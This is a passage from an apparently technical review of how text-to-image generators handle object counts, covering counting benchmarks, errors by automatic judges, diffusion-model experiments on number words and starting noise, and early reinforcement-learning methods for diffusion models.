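GenEval has no counting prompts like this, so Kamath and colleagues wrote a replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts and counts from two to seven. They measure a prompt's complexity by its number of parts, which they call atoms. Each object, attribute, relation and number above one is a part. The bicycle prompt has seven: "four", "white", "bicycles", "in front of", "three", "plastic" and "cows". GenEval 2 has 100 prompts for each number of parts from three to ten.

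People marked each part of each picture as right or wrong. The part-level score is the share of parts that are right, and the prompt-level score is the share of pictures in which every part is right. Qwen-Image with detailed prompts scored highest on both, getting 85.3% of parts right but every part right in only 35.8% of pictures.

Most of that difference comes from multiplying accuracy across the parts of a prompt. With the original prompts, Qwen-Image got 82% of parts right. If its errors were independent, it would get every part of an n-part prompt right with probability 0.82^n.

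| Parts in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with independent errors | 55% | 45% | 37% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen-Image's actual result | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |

On prompts with up to six parts, the model did about as well as it would if its errors on each part were independent, or slightly better. On longer prompts it mostly did worse than that, which suggests that each part is harder to get right when the prompt has many. Each result comes from only about 50 pictures, so the dip at seven parts may be chance.

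Counting is among the weakest skills of image generators. Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the right objects about 99% of the time but the right number of them about 70%. At that rate, a generator would get two numbers right in 49% of pictures and three in 34%, even if it made no other mistakes. *Imag-Eval* (2026) similarly found that accuracy usually fell as a prompt combined more skills, even when each skill was at its easiest level.

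As with the nested string functions, a generator may fail a whole prompt because it cannot combine the parts or because ordinary errors on the individual parts compound. The part-level scores help distinguish these two causes.

#### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues also replaced the detector with a model that answers questions about pictures. Their method, Soft-TIFA, builds on an earlier one called TIFA, which breaks a prompt into questions and counts the correct answers. Soft-TIFA asks one question for each part of the prompt and records the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the two scores are

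part-level score = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

prompt-level score = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

In one picture by the generator FLUX.1-dev, the bicycles were white, the cows were plastic, and the bicycles stood in front, but there were the wrong number of each. The judge, Qwen3-VL, gave a probability of about 0.99 to each of the five correct parts and less than one in ten million to each of the requested counts, "four" and "three". The part-level score is therefore 0.71, close to 5/7, and the prompt-level score is 0.01.

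Given one correct and one incorrect picture chosen at random, the prompt-level score ranks the correct one higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, in which the judge answers a single question about the whole prompt, does so 92.4% of the time. But the prompt-level score can overstate how often pictures are entirely correct. If ten independent parts each have a 0.9 probability of being right, the score is 0.9, but the chance that all ten are right is only 0.35. This is probably one reason why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6% on this score when people found only 31.0% of its pictures entirely correct. The part-level averages were much closer, at 82.8% and 84.4%.

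Question-answering judges also become less reliable on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the same judge and found that VQAScore agreed less with people on generators released after the judge. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because small questions are less sensitive to changes in image style.

### Larger numbers and partial credit

*Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) tested numbers up to ten and avoided the detector problem by collecting 479,570 human annotations of pictures from 12 generators. Its benchmark, GeckoNum, has 1,386 prompts, some of which test fractions or phrases such as "a few". OpenAI's DALL-E 3 did best on exact numbers, with 45.2% accuracy. On the simplest prompts it was right 94% of the time for one object, 76% for two, 67% for three and 44% for four. When prompts used only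 numbers up to four but asked for two types of object at once, its accuracy fell from 76% to 48%. Newer generators score higher, but their accuracy still drops with each larger number.

When a prompt asks for more than about ten objects, nearly every image fails exact match, so the measure does little to separate better generators from worse ones. The usual alternative is relative error, which Liu and colleagues subtract from 1 in their counting reward. The choice of measure can change which generator looks better, as these invented counts show.

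| Requested | Generator A draws | Generator B draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 20 | 6 | 18 |
| **Exactly right** | 50% | 0% |
| **Mean relative error** | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Generator A scores better on exact match, and B scores better on relative error. A is the better choice for someone who needs four candles on a birthday cake. But the number of objects in B's pictures tracks the number requested up to twenty, while A's count hardly changes for requests above five, so there is more evidence that B uses the number in the prompt.

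Relative error can also favor a generator that ignores the requested number. Yue and Vance calculated that a model that drew 16 objects for every request between 12 and 30 would have a mean relative error of 0.27. Two simulated models that loosely followed the request had errors of 0.25 and 0.38, so the constant guess beat one of them and nearly matched the other. Comparing images that start from the same noise but have different numbers in the prompt can distinguish a model that loosely follows the number from one that ignores it.

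#### NumBench

NumBench, from August 2026, uses relative error on a much larger set of prompts. Its 640,000 prompts cover 1,600 types of object and every count from 1 to 100. Some prompts name one type of object and some name two, and some specify a layout such as a grid.

Three detectors examine each picture. For each detector, the score adds up the confidences of all the objects above a cutoff, instead of counting each object as one. The cutoff is 0.7 for requests up to three and falls gradually to 0.3 for requests of ten or more, because detectors are less confident in crowds. With n̂ for the average of the three sums and n for the requested number, the score for a single type of object is

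score = max(0, 1 − |n̂ − n| / n).

Combining detectors makes NumBench scores less dependent on any one of them, which matters because using a single detector shifted the overall scores by at least 0.10. But because the method adds up confidences, a picture with the wrong count can score higher than one with the right count. If a picture contains the requested four giraffes and every detector is 90% confident of each, the sum is 3.6 and the score is 0.9. If it contains five giraffes at 80% confidence, the sum is 4.0 and the score is 1. NumBench scores are therefore useful for broad comparisons, but they don't measure the share of pictures with the right number of objects.

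| Requested number | SDXL | FLUX.2 dev | CountGen | Agreement among people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 26–50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 51–75 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | not reported |
| 76–100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The scores are for prompts with one type of object. SDXL and FLUX.2 dev are general-purpose generators, and CountGen is a method designed for accurate counts. All three get much worse as the requested number of objects rises. Wadhwa and colleagues also report a simpler version of the score, which counts each object above a fixed cutoff as one. It falls in the same way.

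The last column comes from a study in which three people counted the objects in each of 14,400 pictures. For up to 50 objects, their counts agreed fairly well, and the automatic scores had a correlation above 0.80 with them. For 76 to 100 objects, people often disagreed, and the correlation dropped to about 0.40. Generators clearly do badly in that range, but the exact scores there aren't very reliable.

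Half of the prompts also ask for flaws such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". These flaws make the objects harder to count whatever the generator does, which may help explain why SDXL (2023) scores almost the same as FLUX.2 dev (2025). Prompts for a grid scored higher on average than prompts for a natural scene (0.45 against 0.31), which fits Wadhwa and colleagues' idea that objects merge when a generator places them without coordination.

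NumBench also tests five commercial systems, but its results are a poor guide to how well they count today. Its OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3.

### Where the judges go wrong

Detectors have the most trouble with crowds, where objects are small and partly hide one another. They usually count too few, which can reverse a result. When Yue and Vance raised the number of objects requested from twelve to twenty-five, people counted more objects in the pictures from FLUX.2 klein, a small open generator, but a detector called Grounding DINO counted fewer.

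Human counts are also imperfect. In Yue and Vance's studies, the first two people to count each picture agreed exactly on 50% to 82% of pictures, depending on the study, and a third person settled the differences.

*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors and question-answering models with human labels and found that these judges also make mistakes with small numbers. The prompts asked for two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, or for an object with three to six parts, such as a dresser with five drawers.

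A detector's overall pass rate can be close to the human one even when it misjudges individual pictures. Li and colleagues trained a detector on examples of the phones, chairs and traffic lights, and its overall pass rate came within 5 points of the human rate, but it agreed with people on individual pictures hardly more often than chance (kappa of 0.016). Its pass rate was 17.5 points too low for phones, 10.8 points too low for chairs and 42.2 points too high for traffic lights, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

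Question-answering judges tended to accept pictures that people rejected. FLUX.2 dev often drew traffic lights with several signal heads on one pole, and the human labeller considered only 16% of its traffic-light pictures clear enough to count. Several judges gave a plausible number anyway, and their pass rates for these pictures were more than 70 percentage points higher than the labeller's. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about what counts as one traffic light. A second labeller, who followed the same instructions, disagreed with the first about whether a picture was acceptable in 14% of cases, but the gap between the judges and the first labeller was much larger.

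A judge that answers yes to "are there exactly four?" might also answer yes to "are there exactly five?". Li and colleagues checked for this by asking the judge Qwen3.5-27B about every candidate number for each of 1,140 pictures whose objects people could count. It answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, but there were about five questions per picture, and it accepted the right number and no other for only 90.4% of pictures. It accepted a single wrong number for 5.2% and several for 1.8%. It made no such mistakes with chairs but got only 63% of the dressers right.

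More capable judges still miscount. GPT-5.5 counted clover leaflets correctly in 60% of countable pictures and Claude Opus 4.7 in 57%, although the prompts asked for only three or four leaflets.

Giving the judge visible evidence helps more. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) had a model draw a box around each object, check each box, and redraw any that were wrong. A program then counted the boxes. On 117 hard questions, the judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% with this kind of marking.

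Errors like these can reverse a comparison between generators. People passed 71.3% of pictures from Z-Image and 66.6% of those from FLUX.2 dev. The judge Qwen3.5-4B scored FLUX.2 dev higher with each of four ways of questioning it, because it passed too many of that generator's pictures. Traffic lights strongly influenced this result, and the human ranking also changes without them, so the example doesn't establish which generator counts better. It does show that a gap of 5 points between two automatic scores may not be real.

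#### What judge errors do to pass@k

Repeated sampling makes false passes more damaging. Suppose a generator never draws the right number, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of its pictures. After 128 samples, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 0.92.

If the scorer occasionally passes an image with the wrong count, an evaluator would conclude that the base model could nearly always solve the prompt with enough tries, even if it never did. This resembles a model getting credit for a lucky guess in mathematics, except that here the credit comes from a scoring error. When a conclusion depends on one or two passes in a large batch, a person should look at those images.

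A detector that fails to recognize some objects has the opposite effect. If it never recognizes a base model's toothbrushes, every toothbrush prompt will have zero coverage, however well the model counts. Reinforcement learning with that detector as the reward might then teach the model to draw toothbrushes the detector recognizes, and the prompts would seem newly solved although the model's counting had not improved. Scoring both models with a second detector, or with people, would reveal this.

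### How well current generators count

The best generators are now close to perfect at drawing a few objects of one type. In Li and colleagues' tests with numbers from two to six, people judged 92.0% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-2512, a late-2025 version of Qwen-Image, to be correct. The Qwen-Image family still does badly with larger numbers. In Yue and Vance's tests, which requested 12 to 30 objects and used human counts, Qwen-Image drew exactly the right number in 21% of pictures, FLUX.2 klein in 13% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 4%.

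A generator that does well on other skills may not count accurately. In *Imag-Eval*, Google's Gemini-Flash-3.1 scored best on four of seven measures, but not on counting. Across all the generators tested, counting accuracy fell by 71% from the easy prompts to the hard ones.

GenOlympiad, from October 2026, covers the newest commercial generators. It has 801 prompts in nine categories, of which "quantity and precision" is the closest to counting. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a picture meets every requirement, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

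| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.6 | 5.0 |

These scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that several strong generators had failed. The category includes exact ratios, angles and instrument readings as well as large numbers of objects. Progress between versions is also hard to judge. GPT-Image-2, unlike GPT-Image-2.5, was one of the five generators whose failures decided which prompts to keep. This lowered its score on the strict measure, which was only 5.2.

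GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, is a language model, not an image generator. In this test it wrote a web page whose code draws the picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, so the count does not depend on denoising. The pictures are less attractive, averaging 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

The rewritten prompts are a better test of what image generators can do. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt, the strict score of GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 13.2 to 24.3, with no change to the generator. A second run with the original prompts scored 12.7, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-Image-2.5 could therefore already make some of the pictures it had failed to produce, given a different description.

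## How an image generator arrives at a number of objects

Image generators rarely produce the right number of objects when asked for many, even with several tries. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) gave 15 generators four tries at each prompt and had people check whether any of the four pictures was right. Success rates were about 60% to 80% for one to five objects and mostly below 10% for 11 to 15.

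A generator that fails when asked for twenty objects may be following the number loosely or ignoring it, and success rates alone cannot show which. Yue and Vance examined five open models to tell these cases apart, and traced the number word most closely through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

### From the number word to the first denoising steps

Yue and Vance tested whether the text encoders' output still contains information about how large "twelve" is. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the requested number from CLIP's part of the output, leaving out one number word at a time, and then applied the formula to the missing word. It ranked the missing word correctly against another number 98% of the time for numbers from two to eight and 89% of the time for numbers from 12 to 30. Guessing would give 50%, so the encoders' output still contains information about the size of large numbers.

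The image network makes less use of them. Changing "two" to "four" altered the velocity in the early steps 2.8 times as much as respelling "two" as "2", but changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" altered it only 1.3 times as much as respelling "twelve" as "12". The network seems to treat a change from one large number to another mostly as a change of wording and only slightly as a change of quantity.

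To find out when the number in the prompt affects the count, Yue and Vance changed it for five of the 40 denoising steps. Swapping "two" and "four" during the first five steps changed the count for 58% of 64 object types, and 76% of those changes were toward the swapped-in number. Swapping during the next five steps gave a similar result, but from the eleventh step on, it had almost no effect on average.

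Swapping "twelve" and "twenty-five" during the first five steps changed the count for 64% of object types, but only 46% of those changes matched the direction of the swap. Writing the same number in digits instead of words changed the count for 59%. So a large number in the prompt does affect the picture early enough to change the count, but it raises the count about as often as it lowers it.

A newer model, FLUX.2 klein, also uses the number early, but with more success. Replacing "twelve" with "twenty-five", or the reverse, for only the first 12 of its 50 steps had the same effect as changing the number throughout. When the count changed, it moved toward the new number 83% of the time.

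### How the starting noise sets the layout

The picture's broad arrangement is already settling while the number word is affecting it. The velocity at any step gives an estimate of the finished picture, which researchers can compare with the actual result. In a typical run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the coarse layout of this estimate closely matched the finished picture within the first three steps. The count took longer, and after about ten steps it was close to its final value in 47% of runs for four objects and 28% for twenty-five. The detector may misread blurry early estimates, so the true count could settle somewhat sooner.

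Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* that the starting noise also largely determines the count. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 synthetic pictures, made by pasting line drawings of an object onto a gray background. They generated pictures from 100 starting noises, using 3,000 prompts with each. When the prompt requested 30 to 50 objects, about half of the pictures had counts clustered around values specific to their starting noise. With the same noise, objects also appeared in nearly the same places whatever the prompt requested.

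If this were also true of ordinary generators, changing the number in the prompt while keeping the same starting noise would leave the count roughly the same. Yue and Vance tested this in models without such fine-tuning, using prompts of the form "a photo of twelve cribs". For each type of object, they kept the starting noise the same and changed the number. Paid workers counted the objects in 3,088 pictures without seeing the prompts.

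### Order and reach

To decide whether a model follows the number, Yue and Vance take pairs of pictures made from the same noise and compute

order = pairs in which the larger request gives more objects / pairs whose counts differ.

An order of 1 means that a larger request never gives fewer objects, and 0.5 means that the number of objects doesn't consistently rise or fall as the request gets larger. Suppose that requests for 12, 16, 20 and 25 objects give 9, 14, 11 and 19. Every picture has the wrong number of objects, but the larger request gives more objects in five of the six pairs of requests, so the order is 0.83.

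Even a model that follows the number loosely will get some pairs backwards. For comparison, Yue and Vance simulated an estimator that draws

count = request × e^(s × z),

rounded to a whole number, where z is a random number from the standard bell curve and s sets the amount of error. With s = 0.45, the count is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Such an estimator would put 12 and 25 in the right order about 88% of the time, but 20 and 25 only about 64% of the time. After allowing for people's counting mistakes, its order over requests from 12 to 25 is 0.72. With s = 0.30, it is 0.80.

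A model's reach is the range of requests over which the number of objects it draws still follows the number requested. Yue and Vance count a range as within reach if the model orders the requests in it at least as well as the estimator with s = 0.45 does.

| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Median count for 12 | Median count for 25 | Median count for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
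| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.89 | 0.73 | 12 | 20 | 9 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 12 | 16 | 15 |

All five models follow small numbers. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following them soon after ten, while FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image follow them loosely up to twenty-five. SDXL falls in between, with a limit that depends on the type of object. On types chosen because a detector could identify them clearly, its order score was 0.78 and the number of objects it drew kept growing up to thirty.

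These figures come from only 16 object types per model, so the boundaries are rough. The data cannot separate SDXL from either of the other groups. The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is firmer because it comes from a larger test, with 64 object types, nine requests from 12 to 30 and two starting noises. A detector counted the objects in that test, and the order was 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.55.

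Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a real but unreliable ability to draw four giraffes on request. When the prompt asks for twenty, it behaves much more like a generator whose output doesn't depend on number words, so its rare correct pictures are probably luck.

### What changes the count past the reach

When asked for more objects than it can reliably draw, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium keeps the same layout if the requested number changes, as Zhao and colleagues would expect, but the number of objects it draws still changes. Yue and Vance replaced only the fine detail of the noise to find out how much of the noise matters.

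Any random pattern is a sum of waves, some broad and some narrow. One experiment kept the waves that repeat up to eight times across the image and took all the narrower ones from a second starting noise. This replaced 98% of the noise, measured by variance, but kept its large-scale structure.

The table shows how far each change moved the count, as the average size of the shift in log(1 + count). A value of 0.5 is like going from 8 objects to 14, and 0.2 is like going from 8 to 10. The layout column shows the correlation between small grayscale versions of the two pictures for the large requests.

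| Change to the prompt or noise | Layout kept | Change in count, requests of 2, 4 and 8 | Change in count, requests of 12, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| New fine noise only | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Entirely new noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

For small requests, changing the requested number affects the count of objects in the image more than any other change does, and in the right direction. For large requests, it affects the count about as much as replacing all the noise or changing the spelling. Replacing only the fine noise preserves the layout as well as changing the number does, and still changes the count about two-thirds as much.

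People's counts of 16 object types gave nearly the same ratio, 0.69, though with a wide interval of 0.38 to 1.20. New fine noise changed people's counts by 0.30 on average. Counting errors explain only part of that change, since two separate counts of the same picture differed by 0.12.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the large-scale noise determines where the group of objects goes, but not how many objects are in it. Zhao and colleagues' stronger result may depend on their fine-tuning or on the simple pictures they used. The new result may not hold for every model either. In FLUX.1-dev, asking for a different number past the reach changed people's counts more than new noise did, although it didn't reliably move them toward the number requested.

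### Attempts to strengthen the number word

Amplifying the number signal did not improve counting, which suggests that the signal is not merely too weak. Yue and Vance computed the velocity for "twelve" and for "twenty-five", then added as much as ten times the difference during the first ten steps. The order for that pair was 0.41, compared with 0.52 without amplification. For numbers above ten, people found the exact number in 4% of the amplified pictures, the same as with the ordinary prompt.

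Another experiment added the difference between "four" and "two" to a request for twelve objects. If that difference meant "more", the number of objects should have increased. At the greatest strength, the median instead fell from eight objects to four, so the difference seems to push the image toward about four objects.

To test whether one text encoder was conveying the large number while another interfered, Yue and Vance gave CLIP and T5 different numbers. The model's count followed the small number whichever encoder received it, but did not follow the large number from either.

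Changing the wording of the prompt did little. Writing the number in digits, or describing a layout such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", gave the exact count in at most 6.9% of pictures. Guo and colleagues similarly found that splitting a large request into smaller groups generally did not help. Adding "tiny" raised the order from 0.46 to 0.65 when measured with one detector, but there was no clear improvement with another. Versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for small counts did not produce orders for large crowds either.

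### Showing the number as a grid

These failures could mean that the model cannot draw a large crowd at all. Yue and Vance checked by giving it the number as a picture. They cut one object out of the model's own picture of two to four objects and copied it into a grid with the requested number of places. They then blended the grid with noise,

start = 0.091 × grid + 0.909 × noise,

and let the unchanged model carry out the last 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt.

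People counted exactly the requested number of objects in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the words. The requests ranged from 12 to 30 objects.

The contents of the grid affected how often the count was right. In a larger test scored by a detector, a grid of the requested object gave the right count in 52% of pictures, and a grid of a different object in 35%. Plain ellipses in the object's average colour gave 24%, still far above any wording of the prompt. Regular spacing also helped. On a wider set of requests, the share of pictures in which the detector found the right count fell from 47% to 31% when the copies were scattered instead of lined up.

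Yue and Vance started three models from a grid of objects and asked for a different number of them. The models drew the number in the prompt in at most 3.5% of pictures and kept the grid's number in 50% to 64%, after subtracting chance matches. But when the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of pictures.

The number test gave the prompt somewhat less chance to change the count, because its runs began near the end of the steps in which number words normally have their effect. A further test started from almost pure noise, with a faint trace of a crowd of about 18 objects. Asking for twelve reduced the number in 98% of pictures, but asking for twenty-five increased it in only 18%. The pictures averaged 8.3 objects when the prompt asked for twelve and 10.6 when it asked for twenty-five, so even the larger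 request usually reduced the number.

### Fine-tuning on counted crowds

The grids also gave Yue and Vance correctly captioned pictures of many objects. They used 1,653 of these, with 12 to 30 objects each, and 384 ordinary pictures of two to four objects to train a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the model that leaves the original ones unchanged. As a control, they trained a second LoRA on the same pictures but shuffled the number words among the captions of the crowded pictures.

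| Version of the model | Median count for 12 | Median count for 20 | Median count for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuned, correct numbers | 12 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled numbers | 36 | 33 | 17.5 |

With correct captions, the model learned to draw about twelve objects, the most common crowd size in its training pictures. The share of exact counts past ten rose from 4% to 11%, mostly because of requests for twelve. When people counted the objects, the order score past ten was 0.43, not clearly better than the control. The shuffled version drew more than 30 objects for most requests, so the original model's small crowds are not due to an inability to draw large ones.

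Fine-tuning can reduce counting errors, though. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on synthetic pictures, with every count from 1 to 50 equally common. With 1,000 training pictures, the model's average error fell from 5.6 to 2.2 objects for requests of 10 to 20, and from 14.3 to 3.5 for requests of 20 to 30. A model that always drew 20 objects would be off by about five in both ranges, so the number of objects the fine-tuned model drew must have depended at least loosely on the number requested.

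Zhao and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps with 64 pictures per step, while Yue and Vance trained for 1,500 steps with two pictures per step. Zhao's team also tested on simple drawings like those in the training set. Either difference could explain why their model learned a rough direction for large numbers. But exact counting remained poor. No model they fine-tuned this way exceeded 23% accuracy over the whole range, and increasing the training set to 500,000 pictures hardly changed the average error of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

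### Objects that merge

Wadhwa and colleagues, who developed the NumBench test, offer a different explanation. A picture has room for a limited number of separate objects, and a generator that places them without coordination may put two in the same spot, where they merge into one.

Suppose the picture has M regions and each of n objects goes into one at random. The first object always has a region to itself. The second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/M, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/M, and so on. The probability that all the objects stay separate is therefore

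(1 − 1/M) × (1 − 2/M) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/M).

For five objects and 20 regions, this is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.58, so even a request for five objects would fail about 42% of the time.

The average loss comes from counting empty regions. One object misses a given region with probability 1 − 1/M, so all n miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^n. The expected number of occupied regions, which is also the number of visible objects, is

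M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^n].

With five objects and 20 regions, this gives 20 × (1 − 0.95^5), or about 4.52 objects, so the picture loses about half an object on average. Counting pairs gives a close approximation. Five objects form ten pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a region, which makes 0.5 expected collisions. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of objects, so at first the losses grow much faster than the number of objects requested.

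Wadhwa and colleagues also allow for some coordination by placing each object in an empty region with probability λ and in a random region otherwise. When crowding is light, this multiplies the loss by about 1 − λ.

| Objects requested, with 20 regions | Average loss, random placement | Average loss, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

The higher NumBench scores for grid prompts fit this model. But a grid could also raise scores by making objects larger, simplifying the background or making detection easier. Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim that merging is the cause.

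Merging can only remove objects, so it cannot explain overcounting. SDXL, for example, drew a median of 43.5 objects when asked for thirty objects of the clearly visible types. The model also does not explain why a generator draws the wrong kind of object or falls back on a familiar scene size. It cannot explain why a generator draws fewer objects when asked for more, because the expected number of occupied regions always rises with n. FLUX.1-dev drew a median of eight objects when asked for sixteen, but 1.5 when asked for thirty.

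Another difficulty is that the number of regions depends on how large the generator makes each object. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, objects shrink as the requested number rises to about ten, then stop shrinking. Above ten, a typical object's bounding box covers 6% to 11% of the picture, so only about 9 to 17 such boxes would fit without overlapping. In FLUX.2 klein, the boxes keep shrinking, to about 2% of the picture.

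Yue and Vance tested whether lack of space was limiting the number of objects by adding "seen from far away" to the prompt. This roughly halved the area of the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The median count rose slightly, to nine or ten, but stayed there whether the requested number was 12, 20 or 30.

### Habits from the training images

A generator may also have learned what a typical picture of cribs or giraffes looks like, including how many there usually are. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that Stable Diffusion 3 was more accurate for counts that appear more often in the captions of LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images. This correlation does not establish that caption frequency affects accuracy, because large numbers are both rarer in captions and harder to draw.

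Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models on computer-rendered images of one to ten spheres. Some training sets contained every count equally often, while others contained mostly small counts, as the web does. The models learned to count reliably when they had enough pictures. When they had few, counting was especially difficult, and scene complexity mattered more than the imbalance between counts. Restricting the spheres to a fixed pattern of positions made the task easier.

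This suggests that a shortage of examples matters more than their proportions. Web captions that specify exactly twenty-five objects are presumably rare, so even a training set of billions of pictures may contain few useful examples of that number. But Jeong and colleagues only went up to ten objects, so their experiment does not test this directly.

A habit learned from one kind of object may also fail to carry over to others. When Jeong and colleagues removed some combinations of colour and count from training, the models did worse on those combinations, even though they had seen every colour and every count separately. The problem grew as more combinations were removed.

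Some of Yue and Vance's measurements also suggest habits. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was asked for 12 to 30 objects, the type of object accounted for about 66% of the variation in counts, and the requested number for 0.2%. Part of the 66% must come from the detector, which misses some types of object more often than others. Individual number words also seem to have their own associations. In five of the seven tests that included both words, "thirty" gave a smaller median count than "twenty-five".

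### Which tests separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible, and different models may fail for different reasons. But the explanations lead to different predictions for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium when it has to draw more than ten objects.

| Explanation | Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number signal is too weak | Amplify the difference between two numbers | Larger requests give more objects | No improvement |
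| The noise layout fixes the count | Keep the large-scale noise and replace the fine noise | The count stays the same | The count changes |
| Objects run out of space and merge | Make the objects smaller | The count follows the request further | Slightly larger crowds that still do not follow it |
| The model learned few links between large numbers and crowds | Train on many pictures with balanced counts | The count begins to follow the request | Loose following in simple drawings |

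The last explanation fits best. It explains why a number word reaches the image network and changes the picture, but not in a consistent direction, and why a model can draw a crowd when it starts from a grid. The main weakness is that the best evidence for the training result comes from line drawings on a gray background, scored by how far off the counts were. Nobody has measured the same-noise order of those fine-tuned models.

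A stronger test would train generators on realistic pictures, varying only how many captions include numbers above ten, and then measure the order on objects those captions don't mention. Comparing existing models cannot replace this test because they differ in several ways at once. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image have the longest reach and use language models as text encoders, but their image networks and training data also differ from those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

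## How reinforcement learning is applied to an image generator

Zhao and colleagues improved counting by fine-tuning on pictures that already had the right number of objects, whereas reinforcement learning has only the model's own pictures and a score for each. Each picture is scored after the last denoising step, so we can't tell from the score which step added an extra object. Training therefore needs a way to use this one score to adjust the velocity at every step.

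### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Two teams worked out how to apply reinforcement learning to diffusion models in 2023. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treated each denoising step as a decision about the next, slightly cleaner picture. They called the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

The reason for splitting the process into steps is that reinforcement learning has to compute how probable an output was in order to make it more or less probable. The probability of a finished picture depends on every path of noisy pictures that could have led to it, and adding those up is impractical. A single step is easy. DDPO's sampler adds a little random noise at each step, so the next picture follows a bell curve whose centre the network computes and whose width is fixed in advance:

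log probability of a step = −(distance from the centre)² / (2 × width²) + constant.

If a finished picture earns a high reward, DDPO makes each step that led to it more probable by moving the step's centre toward the picture that the random noise produced.

The reward can be anything a program can compute. Black and colleagues used image file size as one of their rewards. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't ask for a small file in the prompt, but training produced pictures that compressed well. The researchers trained on up to 398 prompts at once, and the improvements carried over to other prompts.

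In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method with a KL penalty. They could not compute the KL divergence between the trained and original models' finished pictures, but they proved that it is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which are easy to compute.

DPOK also includes an early attempt at counting. Fan and colleagues trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of four prompts, one of which was "Four wolves in the park". Each copy trained on 20,000 of its own pictures, and in the published examples the trained model adds wolves to match the number in the prompt. The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on human judgements of pictures and their prompts. ImageReward does not count objects, so a higher score is only indirect evidence of better counting.

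Another of their prompts, "Four roses", isn't a test of counting, although it includes a number. Four Roses is a brand of whiskey, and the original model tended to draw whiskey-related pictures. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Fan and colleagues also gave a reason to expect more from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's best pictures. The fixed set contains only pictures the original model generated, while in reinforcement learning each new batch comes from the latest version of the model. Training can therefore move in stages toward pictures that the original would almost never have generated.

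### Making the sampler random

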